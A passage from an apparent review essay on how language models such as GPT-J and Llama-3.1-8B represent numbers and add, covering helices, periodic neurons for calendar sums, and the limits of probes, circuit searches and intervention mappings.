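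The fitted helices also worked in Pythia and Llama, and other researchers have found similar patterns more widely. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes built from sine waves on six models reading ordinary text, including medical and cooking texts. In most cases, the probes identified numbers left out of their training more than 90% of the time. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern matters for arithmetic. Their probe misread the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. When they adjusted these embeddings to fit the pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

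### From two helices to one

To add, the model has to bring both numbers to the last position and produce the helix for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose four steps for GPT-J, which has 28 layers:

| Step | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Represent a and b as helices | The positions of the two numbers | Intervention |
| Move both helices to the last position | Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14 | Intervention |
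| Turn them into the helix for a + b | MLP layers 14–18, with help from a few heads | Interventions on inputs and outputs; the conversion is inferred |
| Turn that helix into logits | MLP layers 19–27 and a few heads | Intervention, but no exact formula |

Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark classified 11 as moving the helices for a and b, five as sending the sum's helix to the logits, and four as doing some of both. When they replaced the heads' outputs with fitted helices and restricted each head to the role they had assigned it, almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect remained.

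"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes patching a fitted helix for a + b into GPT-J at the last token position. In some layers, the helix, which is described by nine quantities, worked better than 27 directions chosen by PCA. This is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix and uses it to answer.

Comparing each MLP layer's total effect on the answer with its direct effect on the logits helps separate the layers that build the helix from those that read it. Layers 14 to 18 affected the answer mostly through later layers, and the sum's helix fit their outputs increasingly well. From layer 19 onwards, more of the effect went directly to the logits.

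The inputs to single neurons changed in the same way. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each neuron's input with a formula made of lines and waves in a, b and a + b. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers for 10,000 possible sums. The fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. The inputs were mostly waves in a and b separately in the earlier layers, and mostly waves in a + b in the later ones.

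Zhou and colleagues proposed a different division of labour for GPT-2-XL, in which attention layers work out the last digit. Their filters show which layers write the short waves, but a layer that writes a wave may not have computed it. An attention head can pass on a wave that an MLP layer computed, as five heads in GPT-J seem to do.

### Is it the Clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know exactly how GPT-J turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this calculation in the model.

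The missing step would distinguish the Clock from its rivals. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the sum's helix as compelling evidence for the Clock because producing it is the central part of that algorithm. But the Pizza, which averages two points and then doubles the angle, also ends with waves in a + b, and a table of all 10,000 sums could store its answers as points on a helix. Such a table is unlikely because the neurons' inputs follow a few smooth waves across all the sums, but this doesn't show which algorithm combines the waves. One way to find out would be to apply Zhong and colleagues' test for the Pizza, which checks whether the model's confidence depends on the distance between a and b.

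The evidence is also weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, where patching in the sum's helix worked less well than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, and suggest this could be because of its gated MLP layers, which multiply two weighted sums of the input. However, the Clock requires multiplication, so gating might make it easier to carry out.

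Kantamneni and Tegmark's claim seems to conflict with Nikankin and colleagues' conclusion that the same kinds of model add with many partial rules. The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to a wave of period 10 can look like one with the rule "the result ends in 5", and a neuron that responds to a longer wave can look like one with a rule about a range of numbers. The accounts differ on whether these neurons follow one systematic procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark show much more clearly how the models represent numbers than how they add them.

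### Where the waves come from

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every model they examined, including several that aren't transformers. The models ranged from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The same waves appeared in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. They appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

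A wave of period 10 in the embeddings doesn't mean that a model can easily tell what digit a number ends in. Suppose a model represents each number from 0 to 999 by a single value:

value = last digit + B × (the number without its last digit).

If B is 0.001, 347 becomes 7.034. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and a linear probe can identify them perfectly. If B is 20, 347 becomes 687, and numbers with different last digits alternate along the line. A linear probe can then get at most 10.9% of the last digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet the wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because the average values for the ten last digits are the same distance apart. Fu and colleagues use this construction to prove that a wave is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work.

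Trained networks can also have a strong wave of period 10 without a linear probe being able to read the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained several designs with up to about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They scored linear probes for the last digit on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger wave of period 10 but scored about 0. Its score rose to 39 when the researchers added each layer's input to its output, as a transformer does.

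The training text matters too. Fu and colleagues changed it, or limited how much of it the transformer could see at once:

| Change | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 64 tokens visible together | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens visible together | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for sequences of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
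| Each number swapped for a random one, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The waves remained after every change, including the last, so the overall frequencies of numbers are enough to produce them. To separate numbers by their last digit, the model also has to learn from the text around each one, including other numbers. The method for updating weights had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon, a recent method, and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another design, did slightly better with AdamW.

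Models trained only on addition can develop the same structure, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If each token covers three digits, 123,456 + 654,700 requires the model to add 456 and 700 and write 156 as the last token. This is addition with a modulus of 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, and the models learned to separate numbers by their remainders for all three. When every number and sum was a single token, sums didn't wrap around, and the results depended on the training method and the random starting weights. This may explain why the GPT-2 models that Zhou and colleagues trained on addition alone developed no short waves.

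The periods also depend on the base used to write the numbers. A model trained to add in base 15 separated numbers by their remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

### Having the features without using them to add

A model can also separate last digits well without adding well. The smallest GPT-2 scored 99.9 on Fu and colleagues' probe for the last digit, although models of that size often struggle with arithmetic. Word vectors are an even clearer case, because a fixed list of vectors can contain waves but has no procedure for combining two numbers.

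A model can also add without wave-like embeddings. In Kadlčík and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 got 99.95% of additions right, although its number embeddings showed little of the usual wave pattern. It might still produce the waves in a later layer, since the helix in GPT-J became much clearer after the first layer.

Fu and colleagues warn against concluding from waves alone that a model has learned modular structure, and name Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition as an example of this inference. The warning is sound, but Nanda and colleagues also replaced parts of the network with the algorithm's predictions, so their conclusion doesn't depend only on the waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching likewise shows that GPT-J uses its helices.

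Changing a model's answer by altering its waves is not enough to show how the model adds. When models got multiplications and divisions wrong, Štefánik and colleagues pushed the internal values towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. It shows that later layers can use the pattern, but the researchers supplied the answer themselves. Identifying the components that turn the waves for two numbers into waves for their sum gives stronger evidence. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, with a small group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

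## One addition mechanism for sums, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does this in one forward pass, and it uses the same small group of neurons for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. The model also represents the months as points on a circle, so it could have rotated half a turn from August, much as the small networks do clock-style addition, but it doesn't use that method.

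### Why rotation seemed likely

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In many layers, the vectors for the months or weekdays form a circle when plotted along the two directions in which they vary most. When the researchers moved a model's internal values along the circle, its answers changed as expected. GPT-2 also has such circles but can't answer the month and weekday questions. Mistral and Llama could answer them but failed at the same problems written as plain modular addition.

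Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on adding 1 to 24 months to every month, 1 to 14 days to every weekday, and 1 to 48 hours to every hour. They also tested the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The calendar and clock questions all counted forwards, so the results don't cover questions such as "what month is four months before July?"

A circle has no beginning, so a model that rotates should find four months after November as easy as four months after January. But Llama did much worse when the answer fell in a later year, week or day:

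| Task | Same cycle | Later cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

Questions that run into a later cycle also tend to have larger offsets, which may explain part of the gap. But even with offsets of 12 months or less, all the errors on months came from questions that ran past December.

### Swapping one quantity at a time

Ordinary activation patching can copy the whole vector at a position, which in this model has 4,096 numbers. Feucht and colleagues wanted to copy only the part that carries the month or only the part that carries the offset, so they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one quantity.

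Let h be the vector in the original run and h′ the vector in another run. The swap produces

new vector = h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h),

where the columns of R are the chosen directions, all at right angles and of length 1. The new vector matches h′ along those directions and h everywhere else. With vectors of only two numbers, h = (3, 5), h′ = (7, 1) and the first coordinate as the chosen direction, the result is (7, 5).

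Suppose the original question asks which month is two months after April, and the other asks which month is six months after October. If the directions carry only the starting month, the swap should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. The search adjusts R until such swaps give the expected answers, while the model's weights stay fixed.

The researchers ran the search separately for each task and layer, using 3,584 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, and tested the result on 512 other pairs. The directions numbered at most 16. The table shows how often a swap at the final position in layer 18 gave the expected answer:

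| Task | Starting point or first number | Offset or second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The first two columns show results for swaps just before layer 18's MLP, and the last shows results for swaps just after it. After the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs into an answer. In ordinary addition, the two numbers are harder to separate even before this MLP, perhaps because the model has already begun to combine them.

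The month circle doesn't seem to take part in this step. Probes found it at the starting month's position in every layer. At the final position, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18. The earlier experiments on the circle can still be right, because moving a month's vector along the circle could change which number the model later uses for that month.

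A search optimized for the expected answers may find directions that produce them for reasons unrelated to the model's usual method. Testing on new pairs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Swaps between tasks are a harder test, because the researchers ran each search on only one task.

### From a sum to a month, and back

Feucht and colleagues copied the internal answer from a sum into a calendar or clock question, using the directions they had found for both tasks. If the model uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months, copying from "6+8=" should make it answer February, whatever month the question asks about. At layer 18, at least 40% of the copies produced the predicted answer in each of the three tasks. For months, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy, and the model answered with a month rather than "14".

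They then copied in the other direction, putting the internal answer from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of the copies from questions about months gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none made the model answer with a month.

These copies also separated questions that have the same answer. Two months after January and three months after December are both March, but the sums are 1 + 2 = 3 and 12 + 3 = 15. Both questions would have the same position on a circle of 12 months, but the copies gave different numbers, so the model had the full sum at this point and had not yet reduced it to a month.

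When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, copying its internal answer into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, it got "twenty months after October" wrong, but the copy produced 30, which is 10 + 20. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to happen after the addition, when it has to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June.

Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model converts a sum such as 14 into an answer such as February. It could use a lookup table, which would need just 35 entries because the sums in these questions run only from 2 to 36. The model's poor results on explicit modular arithmetic would fit this explanation, and they suggest that it doesn't use a general method for finding remainders. When the researchers asked for (a + b) mod k, it did badly for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. Even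 with sums in the same range as the calendar and clock questions, it did worse than on those questions.

The tendency to add 100 remains unexplained. A copy from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes made 114 more likely than 14. The researchers suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified in these questions because the sums are always small. The periods of the waves they found all divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which would allow the model to confuse them.

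The researchers acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays. When they counted Monday as 1, the copied numbers were consistently 4 too high, as if the model counted Monday as 5. In another experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0.

### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lay along the directions that carry the answer. In layer 18, 28 neurons passed their threshold for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Sixteen neurons passed the same threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28 for addition.

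The researchers then set the 28 neurons to zero, or kept them and set all the other neurons in the layer to zero:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets up to 12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, offsets up to 7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, offsets up to 24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

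These neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to all four tasks. They aren't a complete adding circuit, because the attention heads and the MLPs in every other layer were still active. The model also stayed well above chance without these neurons, so other parts must be able to do some of the addition.

The neurons also mattered when the questions were worded differently. On questions that gave the current month and asked in which month a birthday would fall, the intact model got 50.8% right. Removing the 28 neurons reduced this to 34.1%, while keeping only those neurons in the layer gave 51.5%.

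Llama's gated neurons each multiply two weighted sums of their input, after passing one through a function similar to ReLU. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the offset. For example, one neuron's first sum is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. Both are high when the model is asked what time it is six hours after 15:00.

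In ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons receive both numbers through both weighted sums, so the calculation is harder to separate into steps. Feucht and colleagues show which neurons produce the waves for the sum, but they don't derive an exact formula or test whether the model uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

### Adding 18 and 4 on several circles

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's activity rises and falls with its own period as the sum increases, and its neurons write to a circle with the same period. The periods suit base-10 numbers, even when the question is about 12 months or 7 days.

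For the question "what time is four hours after 18:00?", the sum is 22. Each circle needs only the remainders after division by its period:

| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of 22 | Angle for 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 158.4° |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 79.2° |

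On the circle of period 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 7, which wraps around to 2. Each neuron only has to contribute an arrow on its circle, which is longer when the neuron is more active. The arrows in a group add up to an arrow that points at roughly the right angle.

For this question, the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 pointed in the right direction, while the groups with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive. The numbers 2, 22, 42 and 62 have the same positions on the four active circles, so other parts of the model must supply the rough size of the sum. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods. When they kept only the 28 neurons in the layer, most addition errors came from sums of two large numbers.

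The circle of period 20 already contains the information on the three smaller ones, but neighbouring numbers are close together on it. If the model scored answers as the Clock does, with equal weight for each circle, periods 5, 10 and 20 would give 22 a score of 3.00 and its neighbours 21 and 23 a score of 2.07. Adding period 2 would raise 22 to 4.00 and lower its neighbours to 1.07. Zhou and colleagues suggested that short periods sharpen the answer in this way. Feucht and colleagues tested this by removing two neurons that distinguish odd sums from even ones, and some of the probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers.

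To test whether the model uses the circles, the researchers trained probes to read them during ordinary addition, then used the probes' directions to change answers in the other tasks. For "four months after March", they changed the sum inside the model from 7 to 6, which should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many questions, these changes shifted the model towards the intended answers in all four tasks.

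However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size. Results also varied between questions, and the change had little effect on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where some of the researchers work, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The later layers probably also use information that these circles don't carry.

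### Why sharing counts against stored answers

When Llama answers "six months after August", it represents the number 14, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. A value copied from this task into "6+8=", or the other way round, also produces the matching answer there. Together these findings are strong evidence that Llama reaches "February" through an intermediate sum. If it stored "six months after August" as a link to "February" and "6+8=" as a separate link to "14", it would not need to represent 14 to answer the question about months, and we would not expect values copied between the tasks to produce matching answers.

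The swaps alone don't show how the model gets that sum. It could look up 6 + 8 in one stored table of sums that it uses for every task. This is unlikely for layer 18. The addition task has 10,000 sums, but 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution, and each responds in a regular pattern to many different sums. Some may act like entries in a very small table, such as one for remainders after division by 5, but combining such entries is still a computation, as it is in pencil-and-paper addition.

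Goodfire suggests that models reuse the same machinery across tasks because they have to learn many related tasks with a limited number of weights. Storing every answer separately would use more weights.

Naganna and colleagues' work on symbols, word problems and code also suggests a shared addition mechanism. The sharing may not extend to how the model reads a problem, however. They cite a study in which the attention connections that carry the numbers in simple sums were not enough for word problems or code. Calendar questions test sharing more demandingly, because the model has to turn a word into a number, add, and turn the sum back into a word.

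All the swaps and neuron results come from Llama-3.1-8B. Other models have similar circles for numbers and months, but Feucht and colleagues caution that those models may not add in the same way.

### How a neuron can follow both a rule and a wave

Nikankin and colleagues found rules in a closely related Llama model. Those rules and the waves in layer 18 can describe the same neurons, as a made-up example shows.

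Suppose a neuron follows a wave of period 5 that peaks when the sum has remainder 2 on division by 5. Its input is 1 for sums with remainder 2, 0.31 for remainders 1 and 3, and −0.81 for remainders 0 and 4. Nikankin and colleagues' labels depend only on a neuron's strongest responses. The strongest fifth of this neuron's responses would all be to sums with remainder 2, so a rule naming that remainder would fit perfectly, but it would omit the weaker responses to sums with remainder 1 or 3.

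Now suppose there are five such neurons, one for each remainder, and each adds an arrow at its own angle on the circle. For a sum of 22, the neuron for remainder 2 has an activity of 1, and its arrow points to 144 degrees. After ReLU, the neurons for remainders 1 and 3 each have an activity of 0.31, and the other two are inactive. The arrows for remainders 1 and 3 point to 72 and 216 degrees, equally far on either side of 144, so the three arrows add up to a single arrow at exactly 144 degrees, the correct angle for 22. Each neuron follows a remainder rule, and the combined output of all five is also a wave.

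This reconciliation is an inference, although Nikankin and colleagues come close to it when they call Fourier features a partial view of how models do arithmetic and say that some of the rules rely on them. The division between algorithms and rules of thumb is blurred. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix as evidence for an algorithm and Zhou and colleagues' waves as evidence for rules of thumb, although both groups found Fourier features.

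The two accounts don't match completely. Nikankin and colleagues also looked for remainders after division by numbers such as 3, 7 and 13, which are not among the six periods in layer 18, and they studied multiplication and division, which the calendar experiments don't cover. They describe the rules as an unordered collection, whereas the neurons in layer 18 have to write at coordinated angles for their arrows to add up correctly. A direct test would be to label the 28 neurons with Nikankin and colleagues' method, then check whether replacing each neuron with its rule works as well as replacing it with its wave.

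## What made verification possible

Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in a modular addition network with formulas, and the network worked as well as before. Feucht and colleagues did not do this for the 28 neurons they found in Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the main cases to show what the better-checked ones have in common.

| Case | Size | Possible inputs | Mathematics known beforehand? | Strongest test passed | Share explained | Corrections |
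|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition by rotation | 227,000 weights | 12,769 | Yes | Formulas replaced 433 of 512 neurons | 95% of the variance in the logits | Some similar networks use the Pizza; the role of attention is in dispute |
| Largest of four numbers | 8,300 weights | 16.8 million | Yes | Proof of accuracy | 95.3% accuracy guaranteed | None known |
| Combining permutations of five objects | One hidden layer | 14,400 | Yes | Proof of accuracy | At least 95% accuracy guaranteed for 45 of 100 networks | Replaced two partial accounts |
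| Induction heads in a small text model | Two attention layers | Any text | Only for repeated sequences | Unrelated text replaced the inputs that should not matter | 35% of the heads' effect, later 89% | The heads match several tokens, not one |
| Short sums in Llama3-8B | 8 billion weights | 90,601 additions | For the answers, not the method | Removing a rule's neurons hurt the sums it covers | Circuit scored 0.96, where the full model scores 1 | Others found digit groups and waves |
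| Two-digit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | 10,000 | For the answers, not the method | Changing features changed the answer, mostly as expected | No overall figure | One feature had the wrong label |
| Two-digit sums in GPT-J | 6 billion weights | 10,000 | Yes | A fitted helix replaced a number's real vector | 86% of the real vector's effect | None known, but the adding step is missing |
| Sums, months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion weights | 11,538 | Yes, but the model doesn't rotate around the month circle | Values copied between tasks | 86.4% of sums right with 28 neurons kept in one layer, 94.6% with all | None known |

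The shares measure different things, so they can't be ranked. But both proofs of accuracy and the replacement of most of a network's neurons come from small networks that were each trained on a single task. In the large models, researchers changed or copied selected values and left the rest of the model running.

### The conditions that helped

Nanda and colleagues could check every neuron on every pair of numbers because their model had only 12,769 possible inputs. Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so an explanation can fail on texts it wasn't tested on. The textbook account of induction heads, for example, held up on repeated random tokens but missed most of the heads' effect on web text. A complete grid of sums revealed a wrong label in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but most features of a language model can't be checked against a complete set of inputs.

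An exact specification also helps, because it gives every input one right answer and lets researchers say what each intermediate value should be. Ordinary text has no such specification. Even the term "in-context learning" has two meanings, and until Yin and Steinhardt separated them, induction heads seemed to explain more of it than they do.

Even in a model trained on web text, researchers can get around both problems by choosing their inputs. A repeated random sequence has only one right continuation, and the sums of two numbers below 100 can all be listed.

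Researchers can use known mathematics to work out what to look for. Nanda and colleagues used Fourier analysis to derive formulas precise enough to replace neurons. Nikankin and colleagues had no such mathematics for Llama3-8B, and their rules are too imprecise to predict a neuron's exact output.

In a model trained on a single task, whatever lies outside the algorithm is mostly noise that researchers can remove. They can't do this with a language model. Llama can still do some addition without the 28 neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices in GPT-J.

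Finally, weight decay removed the answers that the modular addition network had memorised. With too little weight decay, Wang and colleagues' network computed most sums but also kept false answers it had memorised, so no single algorithm describes it. Language models have to store many facts, so we shouldn't expect even strong weight decay to leave only clean algorithms.

The last two of these conditions are the hardest to recreate in a large model. Researchers can choose a task with a short list of inputs, exact answers and familiar mathematics, but they don't control what else the model has learned.

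### A formula the network seemed to follow

Known mathematics can also mislead. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, which counts from 0 on the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. In base 9, for example, 100 is 121: one 81, two 9s and one 1. The digit at position 1 is therefore 2. The formula gives the same answer, because 100 / 9 is about 11.1, which rounds down to 11, and 11 leaves 2 when divided by 9.

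The networks got 99.83% of the answers right for combinations of numbers and bases not in their training data. Linear probes suggested that the networks followed the formula in stages. At the position of the token for D, one probe recovered B^D perfectly, and another explained 96% of the variance in N / B^D.

Darade and Thorat then tested whether the network uses these values. They replaced what the output positions read from D's position with what those positions would have read there in a different prompt. If the output relied on N / B^D from that position, changing N or B in the other prompt should have changed the answer, but it never did. Changing D switched the answer to the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore took only D from that position, although the result of the division was also available there.

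Probes could read some of these values almost as well before training as after it, even though the untrained network could not do the task. So a value can evidently be readable just because a network mixes its inputs in many ways.

The network may still divide. N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes, and Darade and Thorat did not work out how the network combines them there. But anyone relying on the probes alone would have described a sequence of steps that this route doesn't carry out.

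### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Interventions give better evidence than probes, but more than one explanation can pass the same intervention tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough to examine every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simple logical steps, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a".

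Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logical steps that fit the neurons' values, and found an average of 536 per circuit. They also started from the other direction, with two algorithms, and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithms' steps should. Both algorithms fit perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

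Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but going beyond four operations brought no clear further reduction. Training on a single operation keeps unrelated computations out of the network, but the spare capacity may leave more ways to explain the computation that remains.

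XOR is a weak test, though, because it has only four inputs apart from some added noise, and many descriptions can fit a neuron that has to distinguish only four cases. The rotation formula had to match about 1.4 million logits with five adjustable numbers, which leaves much less room for other explanations, but the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza shows that it still leaves some.

Making a network larger doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

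*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that the circuits in language models need not be unique. Many connections contribute to a model's output, and different sets of contributions can have nearly the same total, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, the small differences between these totals don't change the model's answer. Under mild assumptions, several circuits with few connections in common can therefore reproduce the same behaviour.

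### How the search affects the result

Researchers make many choices when searching for a circuit, such as which kind of ablation to use and how to measure success. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven of these choices, using only options from published work. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

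Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale also used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. These statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one placed the circuit in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but even when it was held fixed, the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

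These figures overstate the problem because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. A third of the circuits had only ten connections and got only about half of the examples right, so they hardly explained the behaviour. Mahale studied one model and one task, and the statements describe the circuit's location, not its algorithm. Still, 27.1% is a high rate of disagreement about location for a method that is supposed to find the responsible parts.

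A search can also hide differences in how a model handles examples of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average the importance of each connection over all the examples and return one circuit. If a model recalled small sums from memory and computed larger ones, these methods would still return one circuit for addition.

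Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small groups of neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model needs to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only for the intermediate answer, here "Simba". The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

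Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Among the questions where the full group worked, such pairs existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. They were more common when the model had been less confident, although Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results. A group of neurons that changes an answer may therefore be one of several that could.

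Yavuz's experiment on capital cities shows how ablation can mislead. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the values hardly changed from one question to the next. The model needed a steady signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

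Feucht and colleagues also set neurons to zero, which by itself leaves the same doubt. Their swaps between questions are stronger evidence, because swapping a signal that is the same for every question couldn't change the answer from one month to another.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Swaps also have a weakness, because they depend on a mapping between the network's vectors and the algorithm's quantities. Feucht and colleagues allowed only mappings that pick out a few directions in the residual stream. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task can fit any network that performs the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different vectors in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has a vector that leads to it.

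Roughly, an unrestricted mapping can identify the input from its vector, determine the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and supply a vector that makes the network give that answer. The swap then succeeds because the mapping itself determines the answer, and the mapping can in effect be a lookup table for the experiment.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using neural networks as flexible mappings. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the mappings matched an algorithm to language models with 100% success, even though those models had random weights and could not do the task. When the mappings could only rotate the vectors, their success rose during the model's training, much as its accuracy did.

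Many researchers therefore allow only linear mappings, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these can also find features the model doesn't use. Suppose one direction in a model's vectors separates "man" from "woman", and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear mapping can link the two, so that copying the gender from a sentence about a woman into one about a man makes the model write "are". The model would then appear to choose the verb by gender.

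Researchers also looked for a representation of the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. The sum 27 + 64 carries a 1 and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying only the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier searches that allowed only rotations had failed to find a carry, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found two directions that seemed to hold one. After the researchers removed those directions, however, Llama still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Similar mappings could also use the difference between sums with and without a carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10, although removing a carry should change these answers only by 10.

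Other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing directions, and Llama may represent the carry in some other way. The successful swaps were still poor evidence that it uses these directions.

*Parasite Features* proves that mappings limited to rotations can also go wrong, though under stricter conditions, so the calendar experiments could have the same problem. Unlike the false carry, however, they have further support, because copies between tasks worked and removing the neurons that write along the directions greatly reduced accuracy.

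### Ruling out false explanations

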